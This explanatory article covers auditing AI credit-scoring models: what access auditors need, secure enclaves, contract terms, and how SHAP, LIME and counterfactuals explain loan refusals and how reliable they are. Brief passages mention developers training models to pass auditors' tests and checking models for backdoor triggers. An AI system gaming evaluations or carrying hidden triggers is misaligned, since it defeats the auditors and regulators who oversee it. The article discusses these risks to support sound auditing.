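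A provider gains by releasing little data if the law presumes it compliant, but has a reason to release more if the law presumes the opposite. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, calls for statistical significance without specifying which presumption applies. Cen and Alur doubt that auditors need more than black-box access under that law, because it concerns a tool's outcomes and not how the tool reaches them.

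The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But they think access to the entire development process is often unnecessary, because auditors cannot tailor a repeatable procedure to every system. Casper and colleagues worry that companies will use such arguments to keep auditors out. They cite Google, which told EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better methods than access to source code.

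It makes sense for the lender to start with queries, since they test the model it uses. It needs more than query access to find the cause of a fault or to show that there isn't one. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had. Without that information, a finding of "no problems" is hard to interpret.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

A provider that hands over its weights risks losing its main product, and partial access can leak secrets too. Outsiders can use the probabilities a language model returns to work out its size and architecture (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Auditors who serve several companies may also carry know-how from one to another, but Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly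 recruit researchers from competitors.

Access to the credit model's training data raises a privacy problem because the data consists of real borrowers' records. Cen and Alur note that even EU regulators may handle such data only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

One answer is on-site inspection, where the auditor works on the provider's premises and leaves without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues add controls that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, document reading rooms and escorts. These measures take staff time, which a small provider may not have.

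A restricted interface makes the visit unnecessary. The auditor writes a test that uses the weights, the provider's servers run it, and the auditor receives only the result. Deciding which results are safe to release is difficult. According to Casper and colleagues, releasing a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, but releasing the weights multiplied by their inputs might let someone reconstruct the model. They propose a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

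Contracts can back up either arrangement with confidentiality clauses and penalties, as they do when accountants audit a company's books.

These measures mainly protect the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that they can expose the auditor's tests to the developer, because the model stays on the developer's servers. A developer that sees the tests could train the next version to pass them.

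A secure enclave is meant to protect both the company and the auditor. It is a processor that encrypts its memory in hardware, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google DeepMind language model, on secret safety prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. In their method, both parties check the fingerprint, upload their encrypted material and approve the code. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the results they agreed to share.

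An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute took under two hours to run, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). But the trial was tiny. Trask and colleagues report that it used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and five rows of data.

The Gemini test was more realistic, but it still required trust in Google, which built the model, supplied the cloud computers and ran the services used to verify the fingerprint. Outsiders could not inspect all of the code, and the auditors at AVERI, a non-profit institute, knowingly accepted this limit. Trask and colleagues say that such tests now depend more on legal agreements and code review than on computing.

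Developers still decide how much outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to the internals of the most advanced systems as "highly limited". Auditors may also get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

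### When the provider holds the model

The lender owes the applicant an explanation, but it can give an auditor only the thirty inputs, the score and its own records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider this the most common position in practice. They imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and prompts for the cause, but it can't inspect the model. The provider can check whether someone tampered with the training data, while an outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) also says that no single party sees all of a complex AI system.

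The lender should therefore negotiate access before it signs, while it can still choose another provider. Lewis Silkin lists audit rights, transparency about training data and control of model updates among the terms that now receive more attention. To be able to investigate a refusal, the lender needs at least the following:

- Audit rights should name what the auditor may examine, including bulk test queries, validation reports and descriptions of the training data. They should extend to regulators and to the provider's own suppliers.
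- Notice of model changes should arrive early enough for the lender to repeat its tests on the new version.
- Fixed versions should let the lender keep using the model it tested. The provider should also keep retired versions available for as long as applicants can complain, or nobody will be able to rerun a disputed refusal.
- Logs should record the inputs, score, time and model version for every request, and both companies should keep them for the same agreed period.

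A version number in a log shows only which model the provider claims to have used. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers can update models silently, and they list proof of a model's version as an unsolved problem for investigators who see only outputs. The provider could record a digital fingerprint of the weights with each score, which an auditor with white-box access could check against the weights themselves.

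A small lender may not get these terms. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 UK survey, the three largest suppliers of models through online interfaces accounted for 54% of reported provider relationships. If the provider refuses individual audits, the lender could accept an independent auditor's report that serves all the provider's customers. The lender would still need to run black-box tests on its own applicants. If the provider forbids even those tests, the lender can't check the reasons in its letters and should buy a different model.

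### Finding the models a company runs

An auditor can't ask for access to a model that nobody has listed. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms named embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to increase most over the next three years. A bank might buy fraud-checking software without noticing that it contains a learned model. Firms reported a median of nine AI uses, and large international banks a median of 49, but these counts include only the uses that firms knew about.

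The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) describes model inventories as common practice, but its definition of a model excludes fixed rules and its scope excludes generative AI. An inventory limited to what the guidance covers would therefore omit the rule that refuses every score under 600 and any language model that drafts the letters, both of which an auditor needs listed. Members of the AI Consortium noted that most uses of generative AI involve several connected models and components, which can change independently, so the inventory should also show how they connect.

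To find missing entries, the auditor can compare each department's list of models with supplier invoices, software contracts and records of data leaving the company's network. Following a few real applications from submission to decision letter may reveal others. Each entry should name the provider, the version, the decisions the model affects, the person responsible and the access the contract allows.

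The auditor can then ask for the least access that would answer each question:

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Would a lower debt have changed this refusal? | Outputs only, from the version that made the decision |
| Do approval rates differ between two groups? | Outputs only, plus data on which group each applicant belongs to |
| Does a feature affect the estimate too slightly to change the rounded score? | Outputs with probabilities |
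| Does the model ignore a feature in every possible application? | Weights |
| Does a suspected trigger activate a backdoor? | Outputs only |
| Does the model contain a backdoor with an unknown trigger? | No level guarantees an answer; weights and training data improve the search |
| Did the training data include loans from a period of biased lending? | Training data and documents about its origin |
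| Did the provider know about a fault before it sold the model? | Internal test reports and interviews with staff |

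## Explaining a single automated decision

If the provider lets the lender send test applications, the lender can compute a post-hoc explanation of the score of 571. Companies mostly use one of three methods. SHAP gives each feature a share of the result. LIME fits a simple model to the credit model's outputs on similar applications. A counterfactual search looks for a small change to the application that would have led to approval. All three can run on queries alone, but they provide different information, and none produces a finished refusal letter.

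### Dividing the result with SHAP

SHAP is a family of feature attribution methods, which assign each feature a positive or negative contribution to an output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what several players earn together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its output with no information about that applicant.

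A simplified credit model with two features is enough to show the calculation. It predicts the risk that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.15. For the refused applicant the figures are:

| Features known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Income only | 0.20 |
| Debt only | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.40 |

Together the two features raise the predicted risk by 0.30. The amount due to income depends on which feature is added first. If income is added first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, an increase of 0.10. If it is added after debt, it raises the risk from 0.16 to 0.40, an increase of 0.24. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so income receives 0.17. Debt adds 0.06 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, so it receives 0.13, and the two shares add up to 0.30.

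On its own, the applicant's low income would add 0.10, and the high debt would add 0.06. The other 0.14 arises because the applicant has both. The Shapley rule splits that 0.14 equally between the two features, regardless of how the model works internally.

For n features the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, such as 0.16 for debt alone. The last bracket is what feature i adds to that set. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, it is always one half.

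Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only this formula meets three conditions. The shares and the starting value must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share must not fall. The proof makes the Shapley rule a reasonable default for dividing the total, but it doesn't specify how to calculate a figure such as "0.20 with income alone".

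### What leaving a feature out means

A credit model expects a value for every feature, so nobody can simply send it an application with the debt left blank. The lender has to fill the gap with other people's values and average the predictions. The two usual ways of doing so appear side by side in Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*:

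- The interventional version draws the missing values from all reference applicants. To find the risk with income alone, the lender combines this applicant's income with everyone else's debts in turn.
- The observational version draws them only from people who share the known values, so the lender uses the debts of applicants with the same income.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent of one another. Features in credit data are rarely independent.

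Suppose a model uses only debt, and predicts a risk of 0.40 for high debt and 0.10 for low debt. Applicants come in equal numbers from two districts, and 80% of northern applicants have high debt, compared with 20% of southern ones. A northern applicant with high debt is refused. The average predicted risk is 0.25, so the explanation must account for a rise of 0.15. The interventional version attributes all of it to debt. In the observational version, knowing the district raises the expected risk to 0.34, because northern applicants tend to have more debt. This version therefore attributes 0.045 to the district and 0.105 to debt, although the model never used the district.

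*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general, and that the choice depends on which of the two goals in its title the user has. For a refusal letter in the United States, the interventional version seems fairly clearly the better choice, because the reasons must be factors the lender scored, and the observational version could list a district the lender didn't score. However, the interventional version can combine one person's five-year credit history with another's thirty-year-old credit card, and the model's output for such an impossible applicant may mean little.

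An auditor cannot tell from the name SHAP which version a company ran. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the observational average, but they then assume that the features are independent to make the computation practical, which turns that average into the interventional one.

Baseline Shapley is a simpler option that fills in every missing value from a single reference applicant. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) recommends it for credit refusals because it needs only the model's outputs on specific inputs, with no averaging over a population. The result depends heavily on who the reference applicant is.

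### Computing SHAP for thirty features

Two features give four combinations of known and unknown. Thirty features give more than a billion, too many to run for each refused applicant.

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of the possible feature combinations. The software picks a few thousand combinations at random, fills in the missing features from reference applicants and records the average score for each combination. It then fits a linear formula that predicts those averages from which features were present, and the fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make this work, which count combinations with only one feature present, or only one absent, far more than those with about half present. With 2,000 combinations and 100 reference applicants, one explanation takes 200,000 queries, so the lender's contract needs to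 permit bulk queries. A second run with different random choices will give slightly different estimates.

The tree version is much faster, but it works only on models built from decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features (such as whether debt is above 15,000) that lead to a leaf holding a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives an algorithm that runs all the combinations through a tree together, tracking the proportion that reaches each leaf. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is about 400,000 steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly.

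The method needs direct access to the model's trees, so the lender cannot run it through the provider's query interface. Either the provider runs it and returns each feature's share of the score along with the score, or the lender gets a copy of the model. The result has no sampling error, but someone still has to decide how the calculation treats a missing feature.

### Fitting a simple model nearby with LIME

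LIME is slightly older. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the observation that a model can be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply around one input. For the refused applicant the procedure would be:

1. Make several thousand artificial applications by varying the applicant's values.
2. Send each one to the credit model and record the score.
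3. Give each a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real application and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Close copies count almost fully and distant ones hardly at all.
4. Choose a small number of features, perhaps five, and fit the linear formula in those features that best predicts the recorded scores, with the weights applied.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. The original method switches parts of an input on and off, which suits words in a text. For loan applications, the software usually varies the numbers instead.

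In the toy network from the opening section, the formula h₁ − 2h₂ reduces to 6 − I − 3D near the applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 1.5, so LIME would find a weight of −1 on income and −3 on debt. Near the applicant with an income of 1 and no debt, it reduces to I − D, so LIME would find weights of +1 and −1. Each explanation is correct for its own applicant. If σ is too large, the samples around the first applicant include many for whom more income raises the score, and the fitted income weight becomes a blend that describes neither group.

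Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. Using 5,000 samples, they could explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

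A LIME weight measures how the score responds to changes near this application. It does not show how much a feature contributed to the difference between this applicant's score and anyone else's. The weights need not add up to any particular total, and a feature with a large weight may not have lowered the applicant's score if its value was ordinary. The method also assumes that a straight-line formula fits the model near the application. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where it doesn't, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind, but the software can measure the fit on the samples it generates. A lender that uses LIME should keep that measurement with the explanation.

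Kernel SHAP uses the same regression as LIME but with different weights. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, which means its shares are not guaranteed to add up.

### Searching for the smallest change that reverses the decision

The better of the two letters to the applicant said that a debt of 14,900 euros would have produced a score of 602. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the lender needs a way to find it among all the changes it could have tried. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) treats the task as a search for the altered application x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

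λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered application, and y′ is the target score of 600. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second, d, penalises moving far from the real application. The software begins with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to 600. It repeats the search from several random starting points because these can lead to different answers. The lender can then offer the applicant more than one answer.

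Which change counts as smallest depends on how d measures distance. Suppose that either 3,500 euros less debt or 3,000 euros more income would be enough to change the decision. In euros, the income change is smaller. The paper suggests dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical applicant is from the median. If that is 7,000 euros for debt and 5,000 for income, the distances are 0.5 and 0.6, so the debt change is smaller. Adding up the divided changes without squaring them also favours answers that alter only one or two features, which are easier to put in a letter.

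In the paper's example, a poor choice of distance gave unusable answers. A small network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 or 1. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned a race of 0.3 for one student. When race was restricted to 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of 8.4 for another student, who had 2.7. The suggested distance gave usable answers, for example that an exam score of 34 instead of 39 would lead to the average prediction.

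For the Black students in the example, the search changed their race as well as their exam score, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores it.

The search also needs constraints, because an applicant can't act on advice to become younger. Age and past bankruptcies have to stay fixed, a credit history can grow but not shrink, and income should rise only by amounts people can achieve in a reasonable time. The search also has to change linked features together. For example, paying off a credit card lowers both the balance and the share of the limit in use.

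Even sensible constraints miss some side effects of acting on a counterfactual. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes an applicant who is told that a higher income would have been enough. If she changes jobs to get it, her length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise, her length of employment grows, so a smaller increase will be enough. The 2017 paper defends treating features as independent because an accurate model of cause and effect is very hard to build and because counterfactuals can help people spot wrong data. That defence is good when the applicant is checking whether the lender recorded her debt correctly, but weaker when she is about to change jobs on the lender's advice.

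A counterfactual explanation gives only one change that would have been enough to alter the decision. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons and finds that nearly all existing tools provide sufficient ones. A rejected credit applicant, for example, learns that having less debt would have led to approval, but not whether approval was possible without reducing it.

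### From attributions to the reasons in a letter

After computing SHAP values for a rejected application, a lender still has to turn them into a refusal letter. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the research group FinRegLab, describes how. The lender identifies the features that drove the result, then maps them to "reason codes", the short phrases that applicants see. Software often does the mapping, but it follows choices that people at the lender made.

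If a fixed rule turned the applicant down, for example because of a past bankruptcy, the lender needs no attribution method but has to name that factor. For other refusals, the lender must first choose whom to compare the applicant with. The calculation above used an average applicant, whose predicted risk was 0.10. If the lender instead used people who only just passed, many of them would also have low incomes, so the predicted risk might be 0.14 with neither feature known, 0.18 with income alone, 0.30 with debt alone and 0.40 with both. Income would then account for 0.07 of the increase in risk and debt for 0.19. The main reason for the refusal would change from income to debt, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

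Besides the two scorecard comparisons, the CFPB's commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar". There is a good case that interventional SHAP meets this test. On a scorecard, where the features' points add up, the share it assigns to a feature is exactly the applicant's points for that feature minus the reference group's average, which is the official calculation. For a learned model with interactions, there is no official calculation to compare it with, so the similarity is harder to show.

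The lender must then keep only the features that counted against the applicant. Some tools in the FinRegLab study ranked features by the size of their contribution and ignored its direction, so a feature that had helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for refusal. Tools that selected the largest harmful SHAP values identified the drivers of complex models more reliably than those tools or LIME did.

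Grouping can change the order again. With invented figures, the shares of the 39 points by which the applicant falls short of those who just passed might be:

| Feature | Points lost | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 9 | Missed payments |
| Existing debt | 7 | Debt |
| Share of card limits in use | 6 | Debt |
| Number of open loans | 5 | Debt |
| Years of credit history | 5 | Length of credit history |
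| Income | 2 | Income |
| The other 24 features together | 5 | Various |

When the features are ranked individually, missed payments come first. When the lender groups the three debt features, debt comes first by a clear margin, at 18 points. Grouping makes sense here because when a model has several overlapping measures of debt, each is credited with only a small part of debt's total effect. The lender can also have the software swap whole groups in and out during the calculation, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) does. With six groups, an exact answer takes only 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant. According to the paper, however, a group's share does not identify which field to name in the notice. If the problem is a low card limit, a notice that says "debt" leads the applicant to try to fix the wrong thing.

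Finally, lenders have to choose how many reasons to give. They usually stop at four, but they have to include every principal reason, and Barocas and colleagues note that neither the statute nor the regulation properly defines "principal". In the table, debt and missed payments plainly qualify, while credit history, at 5 points, is arguable. Blattner and Spiess point out that more information is lost as models get larger, since four phrases may have to stand for hundreds of features.

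Each of these choices is defensible alone, but a lender that makes them after seeing the results can pick the ones that put its preferred reason in the letter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) connects this to one purpose of the notices, which is to discourage discrimination. If the stated reasons need not match the real ones, a lender could give a harmless reason when it actually refused someone because of a protected characteristic. The lender should therefore write down the comparison group, the groupings and the threshold for a principal reason before the first refusal, so that an auditor can check that it followed them.

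### What moved the score and what would change the outcome

In the two-feature example, income had the larger share, 0.17 out of 0.30. But with a typical income and the same debt, the applicant's predicted risk would have averaged 0.16, still above the limit of 0.15, and with typical debt and the same income it would have averaged 0.20. An applicant who reads that income was the main reason will probably assume, wrongly in this case, that a better income would have brought approval.

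Barocas and colleagues trace the difference between principal reasons and counterfactuals to two ideas of what a lender owes the people it refuses. The lender can justify the refusal by giving the principal reasons, meaning the factors it held against the applicant, or use counterfactuals to show the applicant what to do next. A letter with only a counterfactual can give good advice but omit another factor that the model counted heavily against the applicant, such as an old default.

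Blattner and Spiess gave technology companies the records of 3,000 refused credit card applicants and asked for the four main drivers of each refusal and, separately, a realistic path to approval within twelve months. For about 35% of the applicants, the drivers and the path had no feature in common.

The proposed paths often failed to reverse a refusal. On the two simple models, the changes would have reversed 80% and 66% of refusals. On the complex models, which used hundreds of credit report features, they would have reversed 36% for a model built from trees and 27% for a neural network, even though they altered an average of 62 and 137 features. One tool reached 98% on the tree model by changing 235 features, too many for any applicant to act on. The sample included many people far from the cutoff, so the success rates would probably be higher for someone who missed by 29 points. The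 results still suggest that a lender with a complex model will sometimes be unable to give a refused applicant short, honest advice on what to do next.

Offering several counterfactuals increases the chance that one is practical. Barocas and colleagues warn that outsiders could reconstruct the model from enough of them, which gives the provider a reason to limit the number. Advice can also go out of date. If the applicant spends a year paying off 3,500 euros and the provider updates the model in the meantime, the promised score of 602 is no longer guaranteed unless the lender agrees to honour it.

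An auditor who wants to understand the whole model learns even less from one explanation than the applicant does. Günther and colleagues ask how much a single explanation narrows down the possible models. They call it informative if the models that remain possible are, as a group, less complex than before. SHAP explanations fail this test for unrestricted decision trees, and counterfactuals fail it for smooth functions in general. The statement that a debt of 14,900 euros would have been enough is true and useful to this applicant, but the model could still treat the next applicant in almost any way.

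The same paper proves that extra information can fix this. SHAP explanations become informative if the auditor also knows that the trees are shallow, and counterfactuals do if the auditor knows a limit on how fast the score can change. Explanations based on the slope of the score at one point become informative if they are shown to hold throughout a region around the applicant. Usually only the provider can supply such facts, so the lender should ask for them along with the scores.

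## Checking whether an explanation is reliable

A lender can run SHAP or LIME correctly and in good faith and still give an applicant an unreliable reason for its decision. The reason may depend on whom the lender compared the applicant with, which method its software uses, or randomness in the model's training. An auditor can look for these problems by repeating the calculation with one of these factors changed.

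### Changing the comparison group

In the two-feature example, the lender compared the refused applicant with all applicants, and income came out as the main reason. Suppose it compares the same person only with approved applicants:

| Features known | Risk, compared with all applicants | Risk, compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Income only | 0.20 | 0.10 |
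| Debt only | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Income's share** | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| **Debt's share** | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The main reason is now debt, as it was when the lender compared the applicant with people who barely passed. This can happen when many approved applicants have modest incomes but few have large debts, so debt sets the refused applicant apart.

Both columns are correct, because they compare the applicant with different people. The CFPB's commentary describes two comparisons, and an average over everyone the lender approved is not one of them, so the lender would have to show that it gives substantially similar results. Blattner and Spiess describe another practice, in which the lender picks one approved counterpart for each refused applicant. This gives the lender a lot of discretion, because it can usually find an approved person with a similar debt or one with a similar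 income, and its choice determines whether debt or income appears in the letter.

Sometimes nobody at the lender chose the comparison. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient-based programs compare every input with a row of zeros. In a loan application, this row represents a person with no income, no debt and no missed payments. If more income always raises the score, any income above zero counts in the applicant's favour, so low income can never appear as a reason for refusal. An auditor who finds no mention of income in a year of refusal letters should check this setting.

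### When methods disagree

Krishna and co-authors named the disagreement problem in 2022. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six attribution methods on four tasks and measured how similarly two methods ranked the features behind the same prediction. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was below 0.5.

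Explanation methods also disagree in later work. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict diabetes and explained one positive prediction in four ways. Two of the methods were SHAP and integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Both counted the patient's glucose level as evidence for diabetes, but they disagreed about body mass index, which SHAP counted as evidence against diabetes and integrated gradients as evidence for it.

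Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, if an applicant's debt is exactly average but the score falls steeply with every additional euro, LIME gives debt a large weight and SHAP gives it a share close to zero. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, since each follows from its own assumptions. That is reasonable for a researcher comparing methods, but a company writing a refusal letter has to answer one particular question, and a method suited to a different question is wrong for the letter.

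Some disagreements also disappear when the lender turns features into reason codes. If one tool picks a credit card's balance and another picks the share of its limit in use, the applicant may read "debt" either way. Blattner and Spiess had several tools each pick four drivers of the same refusals by complex credit models. Two tools that picked the largest harmful SHAP values shared 1.8 of the four drivers on average, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Grouping the features into 14 kinds of information raised these averages to about 2.3 and 1.5.

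The two researchers conclude that most disagreement among the better tools disappears when related features count as the same, but their figures support this only weakly. The SHAP tools' agreement reached 3.1 out of four when features were sorted by loan product. However, that scheme has only four categories, and even tools that shared almost no features often agreed under it.

### Testing explanations without an answer key

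To decide which explanation tool to trust, an auditor would ideally compare each tool's explanations with the true ones, but nobody has the true explanations for a model with hundreds of features. Some benchmarks use simple linear models and treat the coefficients as the true explanation. Rawal and colleagues object that the coefficients are the same for every applicant, so they can't show whether an explanation is accurate for a particular applicant.

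Blattner and Spiess instead tested explanations against the model's own behaviour. Seven technology companies took part in their study with FinRegLab, and five named the drivers of refusals. The researchers added four open-source tools, two using SHAP and two using LIME. All of them worked on the same 3,000 refused credit card applicants, taken from American credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression (a traditional scoring formula) with just over forty features to a neural network with several hundred, and each refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 10%.

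In the nearest-neighbour test, the researchers looked for other real applicants who closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If those features account for the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbours too. In the perturbation test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. They ran both tests on four randomly chosen features as a benchmark. For the complex models, the averages were:

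| How the four features were chosen | Neighbours the model approved | Change in predicted risk | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest harmful SHAP values (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The LIME tools did little better than chance on complex models but much better on the logistic regression, where changing the features they identified lowered the predicted risk by 12 points, compared with 7 for the SHAP tools. This is plausible because LIME fits a straight-line formula and a logistic regression is close to one. The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones, so a vendor's name gives a lender little assurance. The lender needs to know which method the tool uses and whether anyone has tested it on a model like the lender's own.

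Changing the features named by even the best tool reversed only 15% of the complex models' refusals, partly because a model with hundreds of features gives each one little weight. Comparisons with the neighbours did more to confirm the explanations, partly because people who match on four features tend to be similar on related features too.

For the same reason, the nearest-neighbour test can approve a false explanation. The earlier model used only debt. In a market where 80% of northern applicants had high debt, it would refuse most of a northern applicant's neighbours, so an explanation that blamed the applicant's district would pass fairly well. The perturbation test exposes the mistake, because changing the district doesn't change the score. Blattner and Spiess therefore also changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones. On complex models, changing the features named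 by the four SHAP tools always moved the risk more than changing their correlates did, while for LIME this was true in 56% of comparisons.

Rawal and colleagues are sceptical of perturbation tests. SHAP and LIME also alter inputs artificially, so these tests may favour methods that share their assumptions. The altered application may also describe a person who could not exist. Their alternative, AXE, measures how well someone could recover the model's outputs on real data from the named features alone. It avoids impossible applicants, but it would probably give the district some credit too, because the district helps to predict refusals. An auditor does best to run both kinds of test, because AXE checks whether the reason fits the people the model refuses, while a perturbation test checks whether the model used that reason.

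The study could not test the step from features to the reason codes used in refusal letters, because the credit bureau made the researchers hide the names of some features. The tests also had no known correct answers, so they can show that one tool beats another or beats chance, but not that it found the most important features. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), which summarises the project for policymakers, adds that no tool was best at every task. Besides explaining refusals, the tasks included finding the sources of group disparities and managing model risk. A tool that gives good reasons for refusals may therefore need a separate test before an auditor uses it for another task.

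### Retraining the model

These tests examine a single trained model. If the provider trained the model again on the same data, the result would probably be slightly different, because training involves random choices, such as which loan records each decision tree learns from. The two versions may be equally accurate but rely on different features. This is most likely when two features carry nearly the same information, as existing debt and the share of card limits in use often do.

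Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that this puts a mathematical limit on explanations. The three, who describe themselves as independent researchers, define three properties of a feature ranking:

- A *faithful* ranking puts the features in the same order as the model's own attributions.
- A *stable* ranking is the same for every retrained version of the model.
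- A *complete* ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

According to one proof, no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one version of a credit model relies more on debt, and an equally good version relies more on card use. A complete ranking has to put one of them ahead, say debt. If the ranking is stable, it puts debt ahead for both versions, so it is unfaithful to the version that relies more on card use.

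The reasoning is sound, and the paper backs it with a proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Its importance depends on whether training really produces both versions. The paper argues that it must when two features are interchangeable, because swapping them leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. It also describes how this happens in boosted tree models, which build one tree after another to correct the remaining errors. If the first tree happens to split on debt, it uses up most of the information that debt shares with card use, so later trees gain little from card use. With a correlation of ρ between the features, the theory predicts that the feature split on first will look 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other. At a correlation of 0.9 this is about 5.3, but the ratios in the paper's own experiments were between 1.3 and 2.5. The effect appears to be real but much weaker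 than the formula predicts.

In the paper, 68% of 77 public datasets showed unstable rankings, although another section refers to a survey of 37 datasets. In a more detailed experiment on breast cancer records, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and flipped only 2% of the time. Data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, had three groups of correlated features but no unstable pairs. For rankings to be unstable, features must matter about equally as well as be correlated.

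Some of the reported instability comes from testing each retrained model on different cases. Keeping the test cases the same for the breast cancer data reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435.

One experiment simulated a lender with 10,000 applications and used 25 models trained on the data. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. But five of the eight features were kinds of income, and the most common swap was between salary and bonus. A letter that gave the reason as "income" would hide that swap, so the figure overstates how many applicants would notice a difference, although the paper doesn't report by how much.

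The proposed remedy is to train many models, calculate each feature's attribution in all of them, and average the results. Features whose order changes from model to model then have similar averages, and the lender reports them as tied. The paper recommends at least 25 models, but some pairs need more. The two tumour measurements still switched order 30% of the time with averages over 25 models, and never with averages over 50. By the paper's formula, this pair needs about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%, so the switching probably disappeared at 50 because the experiment had only 50 models to draw from.

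Averaging explanations across the 25 models creates a legal problem for refusal letters, because Regulation B requires the factors that the lender actually scored, and only one of the models scored this applicant. If that model relied on card use, card use is the accurate reason, even if most of the other 24 would have relied on debt. When someone needs to understand a single model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting that model's explanation with a warning. The lender should explain the model that made the decision and use the retrained models to test which features have an arbitrary order. It can then name those features together in the letter, provided that the model in use relied on them.

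The lender can't do this alone, because only the provider can retrain the model. If the provider refuses, the lender can send a fixed set of old applications to each new version and see how often the main reason changes. This test is cruder, because new training data may also change the reasons.

### How much one explanation reveals

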